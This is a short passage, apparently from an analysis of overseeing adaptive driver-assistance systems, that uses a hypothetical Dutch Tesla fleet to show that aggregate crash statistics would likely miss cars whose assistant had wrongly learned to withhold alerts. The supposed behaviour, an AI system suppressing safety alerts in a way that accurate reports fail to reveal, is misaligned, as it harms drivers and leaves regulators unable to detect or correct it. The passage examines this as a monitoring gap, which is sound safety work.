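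Fleet statistics are unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose Tesla's 40,000 Dutch cars had carried an adaptive assistant, and 1% of them had wrongly learned to withhold alerts. At 600 kilometres each, those 400 cars would have covered 240,000 kilometres. Even at ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, we would expect only about 0.34 such crashes among them, with a 71% chance of none. An accurate monthly report could therefore fail to show the authority that those 400 drivers were missing alerts.
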